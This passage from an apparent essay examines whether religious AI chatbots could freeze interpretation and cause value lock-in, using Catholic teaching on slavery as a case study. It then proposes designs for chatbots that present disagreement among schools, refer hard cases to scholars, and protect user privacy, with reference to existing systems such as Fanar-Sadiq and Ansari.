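| One common answer | Falls | Falls | Could go either way |
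| Hardened groups | Falls | Rises | Could go either way |
| Improvisation | Rises | Falls | Many |
| Frozen interpretation | Could go either way | Could go either way | Almost none |

Frozen interpretation can accompany either of the first two outcomes, so researchers would have to count new positions separately.

The survey would need to follow the same people, as Burtch did when he checked his results on contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed. Otherwise an influx of converts or migrants could look like an effect of AI. It should compare people who start using chatbots between two rounds with people who do not, although those who start may already be less attached to their mosque. It should ask for reasons as well as rulings, because believers might keep their schools' conclusions while all learning the same justification from the same model.

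Researchers would have to interview people in person, because respondents to an online survey about the influence of chatbots could easily use chatbots to write their answers. It would also help to start soon, because every year there are fewer believers who have never asked a chatbot. Fatwa archives from before November 2022 can show what muftis thought without AI, but few archives record what ordinary worshippers thought.

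## Frozen interpretation as a case of value lock-in and lost moral progress

Freezing interpretation does moral harm only if some of the preserved interpretations are wrong and believers would otherwise have corrected them. Philosophers who worry about the distant future call the general version of this concern value lock-in. A survey that found no new positions among believers would not by itself show such harm. Shafi'is who combine their prayers in the rain as their grandparents did, for example, have lost little.

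### What value lock-in means

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill made the term "value lock-in" widely known in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He uses it for an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which may cool into a beautiful shape or a deformed one. The blog post identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends towards "early plasticity, later rigidity".

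MacAskill's main example of moral change is the abolition of slavery. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) explains that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade usually took it for an unalterable fact. If values had been locked in in 1750, they would have included acceptance of slavery. A few activists in London began campaigning against the trade in the late 1780s, and within a few years they had a mass movement. MacAskill infers that abolition was contingent, meaning that slavery might have stayed legal for much longer if a few people had acted differently.

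*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could make values last that long. Rulers have often wanted their values to outlive them and have usually failed. AGI might remove the causes of that failure, but today's religious chatbots remove hardly any of them.

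| What usually brings change | How AGI could prevent it | With today's religious chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die and their successors want other things | AI officials do not age and can keep the same goals | Popes, muftis and rabbis still die |
| People lose the founders' records or dispute their meaning | Exact copies survive, and a simulated mind can explain what the founders meant | Texts survive, and people still dispute them |
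| Subjects disobey | AI police and soldiers enforce the rules | Believers can ignore an answer or ask elsewhere |
| Rivals invade or outcompete the regime | The regime has overwhelming force | Rival faiths, chatbots and states remain |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This requires people who want to preserve particular values and have the power to do so. But nobody forces believers to keep asking ChatGPT about prayer, and OpenAI does not appear to want to make the Shafi'i position on prayer during rain permanent.

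MacAskill allows for a less deliberate route, in which the world's cultures merge until nobody is left to challenge the result. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates different things under one term. The objection matters here because a regime that suppresses an idea is much harder to escape than a culture in which the idea is merely unpopular. Ibn Taymiyya's view of triple divorce was unpopular for six centuries before Egypt adopted it.

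Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, counts lock-in among the weak points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill has since tried to give the idea firmer support. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, responds to the objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over a long enough period. In a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists developments that could make effects last: institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, immortal beings, newly designed beings, and people's ability to change themselves in lasting ways. None of these developments is a change in whom people ask for advice, and he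 is not very confident that any of them will happen.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", by which a short period of entrenchment can turn into a long one. Suppose a world government can secure its power for only ten years. If it uses those years to develop technology that keeps it in power for another thirty, and uses those thirty to develop something better still, it may never lose power. A religious movement with a popular chatbot has no obvious way to do the same, though a state that enforced its official interpretation with AI might be able to.

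### The argument applied to religion

The worry about AI and religious interpretation is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some present religious interpretations contain moral errors.
2. Religious traditions correct such errors through argument among their own members.
3. AI guidance could weaken that argument, by repeating the common view and by taking questions away from the people who might revise it.
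4. Therefore errors that believers would have corrected will persist.

The conclusion does not specify how long the errors will persist. An error that lasts thirty years longer than it otherwise would can ruin many lives, but that is delayed correction, not lock-in. To establish lock-in, someone would have to show that AI can keep the argument weak indefinitely.

### Slavery in Catholic teaching, 1866 and 1965

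In the 1860s Guglielmo Massaia, an Italian missionary bishop in what is now Ethiopia, sent Rome a list of questions about slavery. The Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal office, replied in 1866. Scriptural Mormonism's *"Magnifica Humanitas" and "Instruction of the Holy Office"* (2026) reproduces part of the reply in English and dates it to 20 June, but a footnote in Leo XIV's encyclical dates it to April.

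The Holy Office claimed that the popes had tried everything to abolish slavery, but held that slavery, considered in itself, was "by no means repugnant to the natural and divine law". Christians could buy, sell, exchange or give away slaves on certain conditions. A buyer had to be morally certain that nobody had stolen the slave from a rightful owner or enslaved him unjustly. A seller could not knowingly hand a slave to a cruel master, disregard his marriage or sell a Christian to a non-Christian. Christians could even buy someone whom others had enslaved unjustly, if he knew of his right to freedom and freely chose a Christian master as the milder option.

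On 7 December 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, listed slavery alongside murder, genocide and prostitution as an infamy that dishonours the Creator. In 1993 Pope John Paul II cited that list when giving examples of intrinsically evil acts, which no circumstances can justify.

John Noonan, an American judge and historian, argued in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005) that the Church had reversed its moral teaching. Cardinal Avery Dulles, reviewing the book that year, thought Noonan overstated the reversal. Catholics still disagree about this. In a book on the Church and slavery, the Jesuit Christopher Kellerman writes that the Holy Office's reasoning resembles the arguments of American slaveholders. Tom Nash, a Catholic apologist, calls the comparison untenable, because American law let owners treat enslaved people as mere property, whereas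 the Holy Office protected their rights. Nash is right that the Holy Office's conditions were a real difference, but it still let one person sell another to pay a debt. In a letter in The Wanderer's *Catholic Replies*, the priest Brian Harrison concedes that the document, which Pius IX approved, is a "rather embarrassing apologetic problem" for Catholics.

Pope Leo XIV accepts that the Church was late to condemn slavery. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he wrote that the Church formally and universally condemned it only in the nineteenth century, notably under Leo XIII, and he cited the 1866 reply in a footnote. In comments published in National Catholic Reporter, the theologian Anna Rowlands took the passage partly as a warning, saying that a future pope should not have to apologise because the present Church failed to recognise new forms of slavery connected with AI and technology.

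Suppose Massaia could have consulted a retrieval-based chatbot in 1866, with a library of papal documents and works by approved theologians. If he had asked whether a Christian family was allowed to sell its slaves, the chatbot would have found the standard conditions and answered yes, provided the family met them. The answer would have reported the teaching accurately, with real citations.

The Holy Office gave the same answer without a chatbot, and told Massaia that he could confirm it by consulting "the approved theologians and interpreters of the canons", who were effectively its library. Massaia had taken a difficult local problem to qualified people, the step described as essential in the third link of the feedback loop, and they reaffirmed the old view. So a steady flow of questions to clergy does not guarantee that clergy will correct their mistakes.

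A chatbot faithful to the Church would also have changed its answer as soon as Rome did. Leo XIII published his encyclical against slavery, *In Plurimis*, on 5 May 1888, and the chatbot's operators could have added it to the library that week. The danger is that if priests and bishops had relied on the chatbot for the 22 years before, they would have met the approved opinion far more often than the objections to it, and fewer of them might have pressed Rome to change.

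### By whose standard is it an error?

Few believers would deny that some present interpretations are mistaken. According to a maxim of Hanafi jurists, one's own school is right but may be wrong, and the others are wrong but may be right. Agreeing on which interpretations are mistaken is much harder.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to describe progress without assuming a complete theory of right and wrong. They list several ways morality can improve: people can follow sound rules more faithfully, extend moral standing to those they had excluded, start condemning something they wrongly tolerated, or stop condemning something harmless. They concentrate on the extension of moral standing, of which the end of slavery is a good example.

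Other changes are harder to classify as moral progress. The Catholic Church once forbade lending at interest and gradually came to allow it, while most Muslim jurists still forbid it. An economist might call the Catholic change progress and the Muslim position an uncorrected error. A Muslim jurist might reply that the Church gave in to bankers, and see no moral loss if AI helped preserve the Islamic prohibition.

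Some believers go further and regard fidelity as the whole aim of interpretation, because they hold that God's revelation was complete when it came and that later generations can only preserve or corrupt it. They might welcome a chatbot that never departed from the classical works. Yet they too should fear that it could freeze the wrong interpretation. A Muslim who wants to follow the earliest generations has no reason to want whichever opinion happened to fill the most web pages in 2025. According to a well-known hadith, God will send someone to renew the religion every hundred years. Renewal in this sense means returning to the original, but it still requires somebody to argue that the community has strayed.

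The argument can therefore use a modest standard: an interpretation is an error if the community would abandon it, on its own principles, after hearing the best objections. Slavery meets that standard, because Catholics came to condemn it by appealing to human dignity, which was already part of their tradition. But the standard is not neutral, because a community that became crueller would also endorse its latest views and call its former kindness a mistake. Hearing the best objections is supposed to prevent that, but it will work only if the people raising them remain in the community. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill, in his recent essays, likewise regards the best possible future as a narrow target that humanity may well miss. He would not expect traditions to improve automatically if AI left them alone.

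### Who did the correcting?

The Quakers are a better example than the Catholics of a tradition correcting itself. MacAskill singles out Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker in Pennsylvania. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill's claim that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can endure ridicule. In 1738 Lay brought a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to a Quaker meeting, ran a sword through it and splashed the slave owners sitting nearby. The Quakers expelled him. Twenty years later, shortly before Lay died, their Philadelphia assembly agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

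Catholic teaching changed later and with more outside help. Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, but, according to the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, Catholics in the United States, France, Cuba and much of Latin America rarely became abolitionists. One exception was Félix Dupanloup, the bishop of Orléans, who attacked slavery in a pastoral letter in 1862. The United States had already abolished slavery by the time the Holy Office answered Massaia. In February 1888 Joaquim Nabuco, a Brazilian abolitionist politician, went to Rome and asked Pope Leo XIII to condemn slavery. Leo addressed *In Plurimis* to Brazil's bishops that May, eight days before Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

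In *In Plurimis*, Leo XIII drew on Catholic sources that included the sixth-century pope Gregory the Great, who wrote that it was fitting to free enslaved people because nature had made them free. The argument had been available for more than a thousand years, but events outside the Church seem to have made it persuasive. This suggests revising the premise to say that traditions correct errors when internal critics have good arguments from the tradition and outsiders make the errors hard to ignore.

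AI affects those two conditions differently. A general chatbot puts believers in contact with outsiders' views more easily than any earlier technology. In 1866 a model trained on everything in print would have learnt from *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as well as from theologians, and its answer to Massaia might have been that slavery was wrong. A century earlier, a similar model would have learnt mostly from people who accepted slavery. A model can spread a moral change that has already begun elsewhere, but it is less likely to start one. The models in *Argument Collapse* were weakest on arguments that only one person had made, and Lay's arguments were of that kind for years.

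AI could also reduce the number of internal critics without persuading anybody. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses open to dissatisfied members of an organisation, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice). Malki, who left her Hasidic community, is an example of exit. A man whose chatbot privately assures him that his imam is too strict about a rule may stop following it, where he might once have argued with the imam publicly. The congregation then keeps the rule and loses a critic. This seems the most plausible way for AI to weaken internal argument, and it would happen even if chatbots were very good at presenting dissent.

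### Could AI speed up revision?

The reply to Massaia required a buyer to be morally certain that the slave had lost his freedom justly, a factual condition that a good adviser would have investigated. Slave traders in the region got many of their captives by raiding, so few buyers could have been certain. A model with access to the Catholic rules and travellers' accounts of the raids could have pointed out that hardly any purchase qualified, apart from those in which the captive chose a Christian master. This advice would have come close to a ban without contradicting the approved theology.

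Muftis and rabbis could use AI in this way now. If a jurist allows a financial product on condition that buyers understand it, the jurist could ask a model for evidence of whether they do. AI could also help laypeople by finding forgotten minority opinions. A woman who disputes a ruling on her divorce could cite them, provided they are real.

Faster revision would not necessarily be progress. Buchanan and Powell think that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel secure, and can lose this concern when they feel threatened. If so, frightened communities could use the same tools to justify exclusion more quickly. For example, a scholar in a civil war could use them to find a forgotten opinion that permits him to seize his neighbours' property.

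MacAskill's remedy for lock-in is a "morally exploratory world", which Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes as one that keeps humanity's options open as far as possible. *Viatopia*, the title of a January 2026 piece in Forethought's list of his work, is his name for a state of society from which people could still reach a very good future without agreeing beforehand on what it would be. For religion, this would favour many communities that can see one another's results over one community that revises quickly.

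### Replacement by a secular default

Traditions could also lose influence without freezing first. General chatbots seldom bring up religion when people ask for personal advice. If believers gradually took their moral views from such answers, written rulings might stay unchanged while fewer people lived by them. Historians would then find a frozen tradition, but it would have frozen because it was losing members.

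Replacement seems more likely than freezing for believers who have weak ties to a congregation and ask general moral questions. Freezing is more likely when people ask explicitly religious questions and the system draws on a closed library. Both can happen at once, because as moderate believers drift towards secular advice, those who remain may be the ones who most want the old rulings.

The outside influence that pushed the Church in the right direction on slavery was partly religious. The dissenters whom Reason credits with starting the campaign against slavery argued from scripture with people who accepted its authority. Someone secular may see replacement as progress, but if every tradition merged into the moderate opinions of a few AI companies, there would be fewer people like Lay. Those opinions probably include some errors, which would be harder to notice if nobody lived by anything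 else. In MacAskill's terms, replacement could come closer to value lock-in than frozen interpretation does, because it would affect all the traditions at once.

### Updating a model and updating a text

One reply to fears of lock-in is that developers can release a new version of a chatbot every few months, whereas nobody can revise a sacred text such as the Qur'an. Commercial AI is therefore almost the opposite of the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, which keeps exact copies of its goals and checks itself against them.

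But traditions can revise a ruling without changing a text. The Church left its reply to Massaia unamended but published other documents, and Catholics stopped relying on the old one. Because the old reply survives, Harrison, Kellerman and Nash can still argue about it. Chatbot users usually have no such record, so a Catholic whose chatbot switched from defending slavery to condemning it would have the right answer without the reasons, and he might lose that answer with the next update.

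A related problem is that chatbots could make religious history look more consistent than it was. If a Catholic chatbot learnt only from articles like Nash's, it would tell users that the Church's teaching on slavery had been constant. Users could believe this and still firmly oppose slavery, but they would not learn of a well-documented precedent for change, which someone who wanted to revise a different teaching might need.

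Being able to update a model matters only if someone wants to do so. A developer has reason to fix wrong citations because such errors embarrass the company. It has less reason to take sides when a jurist challenges what most Muslims believe, and many people would object if it did.

### Teaching a model the direction of moral change

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues worried that a model trained on current human preferences would learn and reinforce current moral blind spots. As a technical remedy, they proposed "progress alignment", which means training models on how values change as well as on what they are now.

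They gathered text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and built 18 language models to represent different periods. They then set three tasks for an AI: keeping up with changing values, predicting how they would change next, and managing the mutual influence between its own values and those of people. One of their basic methods treats preferences at successive dates as points on a line and extends the line into the future.

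Knowing the direction of a trend does not tell us whether it is good. According to the Slave Voyages database, European and American ships took roughly 0.3 million captives from Africa in the sixteenth century, 1.9 million in the seventeenth and 6.5 million in the eighteenth. Someone extending that trend in 1780 would have predicted still more slavery, just before the London campaign against it began. To train a model on progress, researchers must first decide which changes were progress, and that decision relies on present values. Their historical models were also built from Llama 3, a modern model already trained on a great deal of twenty-first-century text, so the "thirteenth-century" model probably retained some modern influence.

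Members of religious traditions have an additional objection. A Catholic bishop would want an argument from scripture and earlier teaching before accepting a teaching, and a program's prediction that the Church is heading towards it does not provide one. A prediction might still be useful as a prompt, because if a model forecast that Catholics in 2100 would condemn something they now accept, theologians could ask why and look for the arguments themselves.

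The proposal has influenced research more than products, and no leading developer seems to have adopted it. Qiu later led the study containing the mathematical model of lock-in. In that study, Qiu and colleagues name slavery as a harmful belief on which a population might converge. They acknowledge that some forces, including users' fact-checking, work against lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are.

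### How strong a form of lock-in?

People use "lock-in" for very different lengths of time. *What is lock-in?* lists several definitions. For Riedel, values become locked in when a single AGI-based authority governs the world and its values never change. A looser definition requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways* uses the word for any feature of culture that stays stable for centuries or longer.

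A simple calculation shows how far apart these are. Suppose a community has the same chance each year of correcting a particular moral error. The chances in the table are invented.

| Chance of correction each year | Average wait | Chance the error lasts a century | Chance it lasts a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 2.5% | 40 years | 8% | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
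| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 95% | 61% |

If AI halved a community's yearly chance of correcting an error from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the average wait for a correction would grow by 20 years. That would be a serious harm, and evidence on how people use chatbots makes an effect of that size plausible, though nobody has measured it. For errors to typically last for centuries, AI would have to cut the chance by nine-tenths or more. For an error to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of correction would have to fall below about one in 1.4 million. Gradual changes in habit could hardly achieve that, because one schism, migration or rediscovered manuscript would be enough to restart the debate.

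The religious case therefore supports a weak form of lock-in: some moral errors may last decades longer than they otherwise would, mostly in communities that rely on closed systems or lose their critics. Lock-in could last for centuries if a state made its own religious chatbot the only legal one, punished rival rulings and monitored what believers asked. But the main cause would then be the state's power rather than the feedback loop, which governments have rarely needed when they tried to freeze interpretation.

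A delay of a few decades in correcting errors in religious interpretation could have long-term effects if MacAskill is right that a period of rigidity may begin this century. Whoever gained lasting power would bring the religious interpretations of the time with them, so an error that believers would otherwise have corrected in twenty years could last as long as the regime.

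## Designing AI guidance that shows disagreement and refers people to scholars

A chatbot that answered Massaia from a library of approved theologians would have reported the Church's teaching on slavery accurately but left out the people who thought it wrong. A better chatbot would show who disagrees and why, refer difficult cases to scholars, and let those scholars see what believers are asking. Existing systems do parts of this, but none seems to do all of it.

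### Sorting the question

A careful system would first work out what kind of question it has received, because a date and a divorce need different treatment.

| Kind of question | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | When did the Second Vatican Council end? | Answer and cite a source |
| Settled rule | Must Muslims fast in Ramadan? | State the rule and its usual exemptions |
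| Disputed rule | May Jews eat rice at Passover? | Ask which community the person belongs to and give the positions |
| Personal case | Am I still married after what I said last night? | Explain the law in general and refer the person to a scholar |
| New case | May I wear this newly invented sensor on the Sabbath? | Admit that it has found no ruling, refer the person and log the question |

People often phrase questions about their own lives in general terms. A man who asks "How many divorces end a marriage?" may have just quarrelled with his wife. Kadous (2026), in *Islamic Reflections on Anthropic's Constitution*, cites al-Nawawi's advice that a mufti should bring out the implicit question behind the explicit one. A chatbot could often do this by asking whether something has happened to prompt the question.

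The closest existing example is Fanar-Sadiq, the part of Qatar's Fanar platform that answers questions about Islam. It replaced a system that put every question through a single process (*Fanar 2.0*, 2026). Fanar-Sadiq sorts questions into nine kinds, including rulings, Qur'an passages, inheritance shares and prayer times, and sends them to different programs (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, *Fanar-Sadiq*, 2026). It has no category for personal or new cases, so it presumably treats these as ordinary requests for rulings. It sorted 90.1 per cent of 705 real questions correctly, only slightly more than GPT-5 (89.3 per cent) or Gemini (89.7 per cent) alone.

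New cases would be harder to recognise because they are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives all 1,000 of the invented city's yearly questions, 20 of which raise new points. If it recognises three-quarters of those and mistakes 5 per cent of the other 980 for new, it will refer 64 questions to the muftis, only 15 of them new. The muftis would still see three-quarters of the new points while reading about a sixteenth of the questions, so developers should tolerate many needless referrals.

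### Asking for missing facts

Muslim jurists call the work of establishing what a case involves *taswir*, and Kadous thinks AI developers should copy it. He cites Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century jurist, who taught that fatwas change with time, place, conditions and customs. A chatbot could reasonably ask about these. To answer a question about joining prayers in the rain, it needs to know which prayers the person means, whether he prays at a mosque, and which school he or his mosque follows.

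If an AI adviser asked too many questions, people would switch to a chatbot that asks none. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025) quotes two scholars of civic design who think efficiency suits systems with "clear, universal, and transactional" goals, but some friction helps when a system affects people's everyday lives. Someone who asks when the sunset prayer is should have to give only a location, but the adviser should ask for it rather than guess. When Fanar-Sadiq cannot identify a location, it gives the prayer times for Doha with a disclaimer, and a user in Jakarta who overlooked the disclaimer could easily pray too early.

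Many believers do not know which school of law they follow, so the chatbot could ask where they usually pray. It could give all the positions to a convert who has no mosque yet. It should delete the user's answers after the conversation unless the user wants them saved, because a record of somebody's sect is dangerous in some countries.

### Finding every position and dating it

A retrieval system may find passages from only one school. Fanar-Sadiq retrieves up to 12 documents by default. If Malikis wrote a twentieth of the relevant passages in a library, and the search favoured no school, there would be a 54 per cent chance that none of the 12 was Maliki (0.95¹²). Abbas and colleagues mention a step that enforces variety among sources, but 12 different websites could still all give the Hanafi view. Running a separate search for each school would solve this if someone had labelled the passages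 by school.

The labels should also record who issued a passage, when and for whom. A chatbot could then present the Jordanian board's resolution on rain as a 2009 instruction to Jordan's imams, which is much less likely to mislead a Hanafi in Lahore.

Dates matter most when an authority has changed its teaching. A Catholic library might well contain both the Catechism's old text on the death penalty and Pope Francis's revision, which rules the penalty out. If someone asks when the Church permits executions, the chatbot might retrieve the old text because its wording is closer to the question. The library should keep that text, mark it as superseded in August 2018 and link it to the new one. The chatbot could then give the present teaching first and mention the change. It could add that some Catholics think the revision contradicts earlier teaching, while the Vatican's doctrinal office called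 it a development.

### A worked answer

Suppose a woman in Bradford asks whether she may join her prayers because it is raining. She has told the chatbot that she means the sunset and night prayers, that she is walking to a mosque, and that she does not know which school she follows. The answer might read:

> The Sunni schools disagree about joining prayers because of rain. Malikis and Hanbalis let people join the sunset and night prayers, but not the noon and afternoon prayers. They cite early Muslims who did so, and the hardship of walking home in the rain and dark. Shafi'is allow both pairs because they think a report that the Prophet joined both pairs "without fear or travel" refers to rain. Hanafis allow neither. They hold that the Qur'an gives each prayer its own time, and that only pilgrims at Arafat and Muzdalifa join them. If your mosque joins the prayers tonight, its imam is probably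 following one of the first two views, and you can ask him which. If you can't, praying each prayer in its own time is valid in all four schools.

Below its answer, the chatbot would link each position to a dated source. If the woman had said she was Hanafi, it would start with the Hanafi rule and note in one sentence that other schools differ.

If she replied "so can I join them or not?", the model should direct her to her mosque's practice rather than to its own most probable answer. Users would then get different answers depending on where they pray, much as they would from their imams.

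### Declining, referring and logging

FiqhQA's abstention test showed that models are unreliable at determining when to decline to answer, so a developer should not rely on a model's confidence alone. A rule that requires sources is easier to enforce. The researcher at the Leibniz-Zentrum Moderner Orient told chatbots to reply "no reliable evidence found" if they could not support an answer. An app that Google features on its site for AI developers has a stricter rule. It searches 145,000 questions that scholars have already answered, cites the scholar and school behind each answer, and refuses any question the collection does not cover. But refusal alone does not resolve a new question, which still needs to reach a scholar.

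A better system would do more than suggest consulting a scholar. It would help the user write down the facts, list several scholars with their schools and languages, and send the summary to the chosen one if the user agrees. But scholars could handle only a limited number of referrals. If ChatGPT referred just 1 per cent of its 70 million weekly religious questions, clergy would receive 700,000 more a week. The system would have to group similar questions so that a scholar could answer them once and publish the reply.

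The operator of an AI adviser could keep a log of the questions people ask. Every month the operator would remove names, combine questions that raise the same point and send the list to scholars from several schools. Their signed and dated answers would go into the adviser's library. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because a question about an unusual divorce in a small village can identify the couple. The operator should ask permission before sending any question that only one person has raised.

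According to Ansari's project page, the developers log conversations but not accounts or internet addresses, and will delete a log on request. The same page describes user logins and password-reset emails, so the statement about accounts may be out of date.

Developers should keep the chatbot's own answers out of both the library and the next model's training data. They should be similarly careful with user ratings, because people are likely to approve of answers that permit what they want to do. Developers cannot stop users from posting the chatbot's answers elsewhere on the web, but they can give priority to texts signed by a named scholar. Using only texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would also keep AI-written answers out, but the library would then leave out everything scholars have written since.

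### What existing systems do

Kadous's team began the Ansari chatbot in 2023. According to MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), it retrieves and cites passages from the Qur'an, hadith collections and encyclopaedias of Islamic law, but does not replace scholars on complex personal rulings. Ahmad lists "multiple scholarly views" among its features. The Ansari Project publishes the code, so scholars can check how the chatbot searches and which instructions it follows. But its setup instructions require access to OpenAI's models, and an alternative version runs on Anthropic's Claude, so nobody outside those companies can check how the models weigh the passages.

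A reader who commented on the MuslimMatters article had asked the chatbot Ansari about a hadith that Adam was sixty cubits (about 90 feet) tall. It replied that the hadith was "100% authentic" and that the early earth might have had different gravity. Another reader suggested that the height described Adam in paradise and that he was an ordinary tall man on earth. Ansari may have been right that scholars accept the hadith as authentic, but by the first reader's account it defended one interpretation without offering another. This illustrates a gap in the design, though one complaint is little evidence of how often it happens.

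Qatar's religious affairs ministry runs Fatwa Chat, which searches more than 400,000 fatwas and works through WhatsApp and Telegram. IslamOnline (2026) reports that the service passes new and complex questions to muftis, making it the closest existing system to the one described here. The fatwas are connected to a single website, Islamweb, so the size of the collection does not guarantee that it covers a range of schools. The ministry claims that 99 per cent of users are satisfied, but an official gave that figure at an event IslamOnline co-organised, and the report does not explain how the ministry measured it. By comparison, users of Fanar-Sadiq liked 77.4 per cent of the 6,441 answers they rated, though the system had been used about 1.9 million times.

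Fanar-Sadiq handles disagreement best in inheritance cases. Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband, a mother, two half-brothers on her mother's side and one full brother. Under Hanafi and Hanbali law, the husband takes half, the mother a sixth and the half-brothers a third, which leaves nothing for the full brother. Under Maliki and Shafi'i law, all three brothers share the third. Abbas and colleagues designed its inheritance calculator to show each school's complete division in disputed cases like this, so users can compare the results without mixing the schools' rules.

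The same system hides a disagreement about *zakat*, the yearly alms that Muslims owe if their wealth reaches a threshold. Some scholars set the threshold at the value of 85 grams of gold and others at that of 595 grams of silver. The calculator uses whichever is lower, because more people then have to give to the poor. If gold costs 70 times as much as silver, the gold threshold is ten times the silver one, so the calculator will tell some users to pay even though scholars who use the gold threshold would exempt them.

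Smaller services differ in how they handle disagreement. umma.ru's *How It Works* explains that its assistant gives the different positions when scholars disagree, although the assistant draws heavily on the site's own articles and the works of one theologian, Shamil Alyautdinov. Gloo, an American company that supplies technology to churches, builds what its executive Nick Skytland calls "harnesses", which add guardrails to a model and monitor its content to keep it "theologically aligned". A guardrail could make a chatbot mention other churches' views or stop it from doing so. A Baptist church might reasonably want its chatbot to teach believers' baptism, but its members would learn more if the chatbot also explained why Catholics baptise infants.

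### The rules for general-purpose models

ChatGPT probably receives most of the religious questions people ask AI, so OpenAI's rules matter more than any religious developer's. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude hardly mention religion, so the companies' general rules on contested subjects apply. The Model Spec instructs models to describe significant viewpoints fairly and not to present minority views as widely accepted. This is sensible, but applying it requires deciding whose acceptance counts. For example, Ibn Taymiyya's view of triple divorce is a minority opinion among classical jurists but is the law in Egypt.

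Kadous quotes instructions in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that can conflict. Claude should show "professional reticence" about its opinions on contested political topics, partly because a model with millions of users could make people's views more alike. But it should also avoid "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Kadous objects that the document does not explain when one instruction should override the other.

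The conflict is easy to avoid for most religious law, because Claude can accurately report what Hanafis and Shafi'is hold without giving its own opinion. It is harder to avoid when someone asks whether God exists or which religion to join. The constitution also only states intentions, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model may not always live up to it.

Anthropic has consulted religious thinkers, including Catholics, about the constitution and holds meetings with people of several faiths. Kadous and Skytland have attended. Chloe Lubinski, who chairs the meetings and leads the company's research on "wisdom traditions", says Anthropic tries not to align Claude with any one tradition and passes the participants' comments to its leaders. Anthropic chooses whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

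Critics think consultation does not go far enough. Kadous cites Abiri's argument that "corporate transparency, however admirable, is not democratic legitimacy", and Rozenshtein's complaint that the constitution is "aggressively WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Rozenshtein thinks it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern and neglects traditions built around family or community. A model that always focuses on the user's wishes may therefore give religious advice without mentioning his congregation's practice.

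### Three ways for a model to be pluralist

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three ways a model can represent many views. An "Overton" pluralist model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, gives all the reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer chooses. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

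The answer about rain is an Overton answer, which suits people who do not know their school or who want to study the question. A Hanafi who only wants to know how to pray would find it tiresome. He needs a model that can be steered to his school, but steering can fail if the model knows that school poorly. In *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi study how two widely used Arabic models handle Maliki questions and whether better prompts make them follow that school more faithfully. A steerable model should still mention that other schools exist, since otherwise it could harden the divisions between them.

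Distributional answers would be a bad way to advise anyone. If a quarter of replies followed each Sunni school, a man could be told on Monday that he may combine two daily prayers and on Tuesday that he may not. But a distributional model could help researchers estimate what a population would say, and comparing an ordinary model with a population could show which groups the model under-represents. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard post-training may make a model's answers match a population's less closely. Even a perfect match would reproduce today's proportions, so a new opinion would get space only in proportion to its current support, which would not help its supporters win an argument.

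### What the design costs

Showing several rulings makes it easier to pick the most convenient one. Jurists have long criticised people who collect concessions from different schools, and Binyamin Chuta predicts that AI users will do this. Giving reasons with the rulings might help a little, because someone who has read why the Malikis limit joining prayers to the evening has at least seen an argument against his preference. Keeping each school's rules together, as Fanar-Sadiq does for inheritance, would also prevent some combinations that no school accepts, such as a marriage with neither guardian nor witnesses.

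The opposite problem is that everyone may adopt the strictest ruling. The answer to the woman in Bradford ends with a practice that every school accepts, which helps someone who has to decide within minutes. If a chatbot always recommended such a practice, Malikis and Shafi'is would gradually stop using a concession their schools allow. Soloveitchik described Orthodox Jews becoming more alike in this way as they tried to satisfy every opinion. A chatbot should therefore suggest the practice every school accepts only when a person cannot find out what their community does.

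Some people will find several answers confusing. Islamic law lets laypeople defer to a qualified jurist, so it is reasonable for them to want one ruling. The chatbot should give a single ruling if the user has named a school or a mosque.

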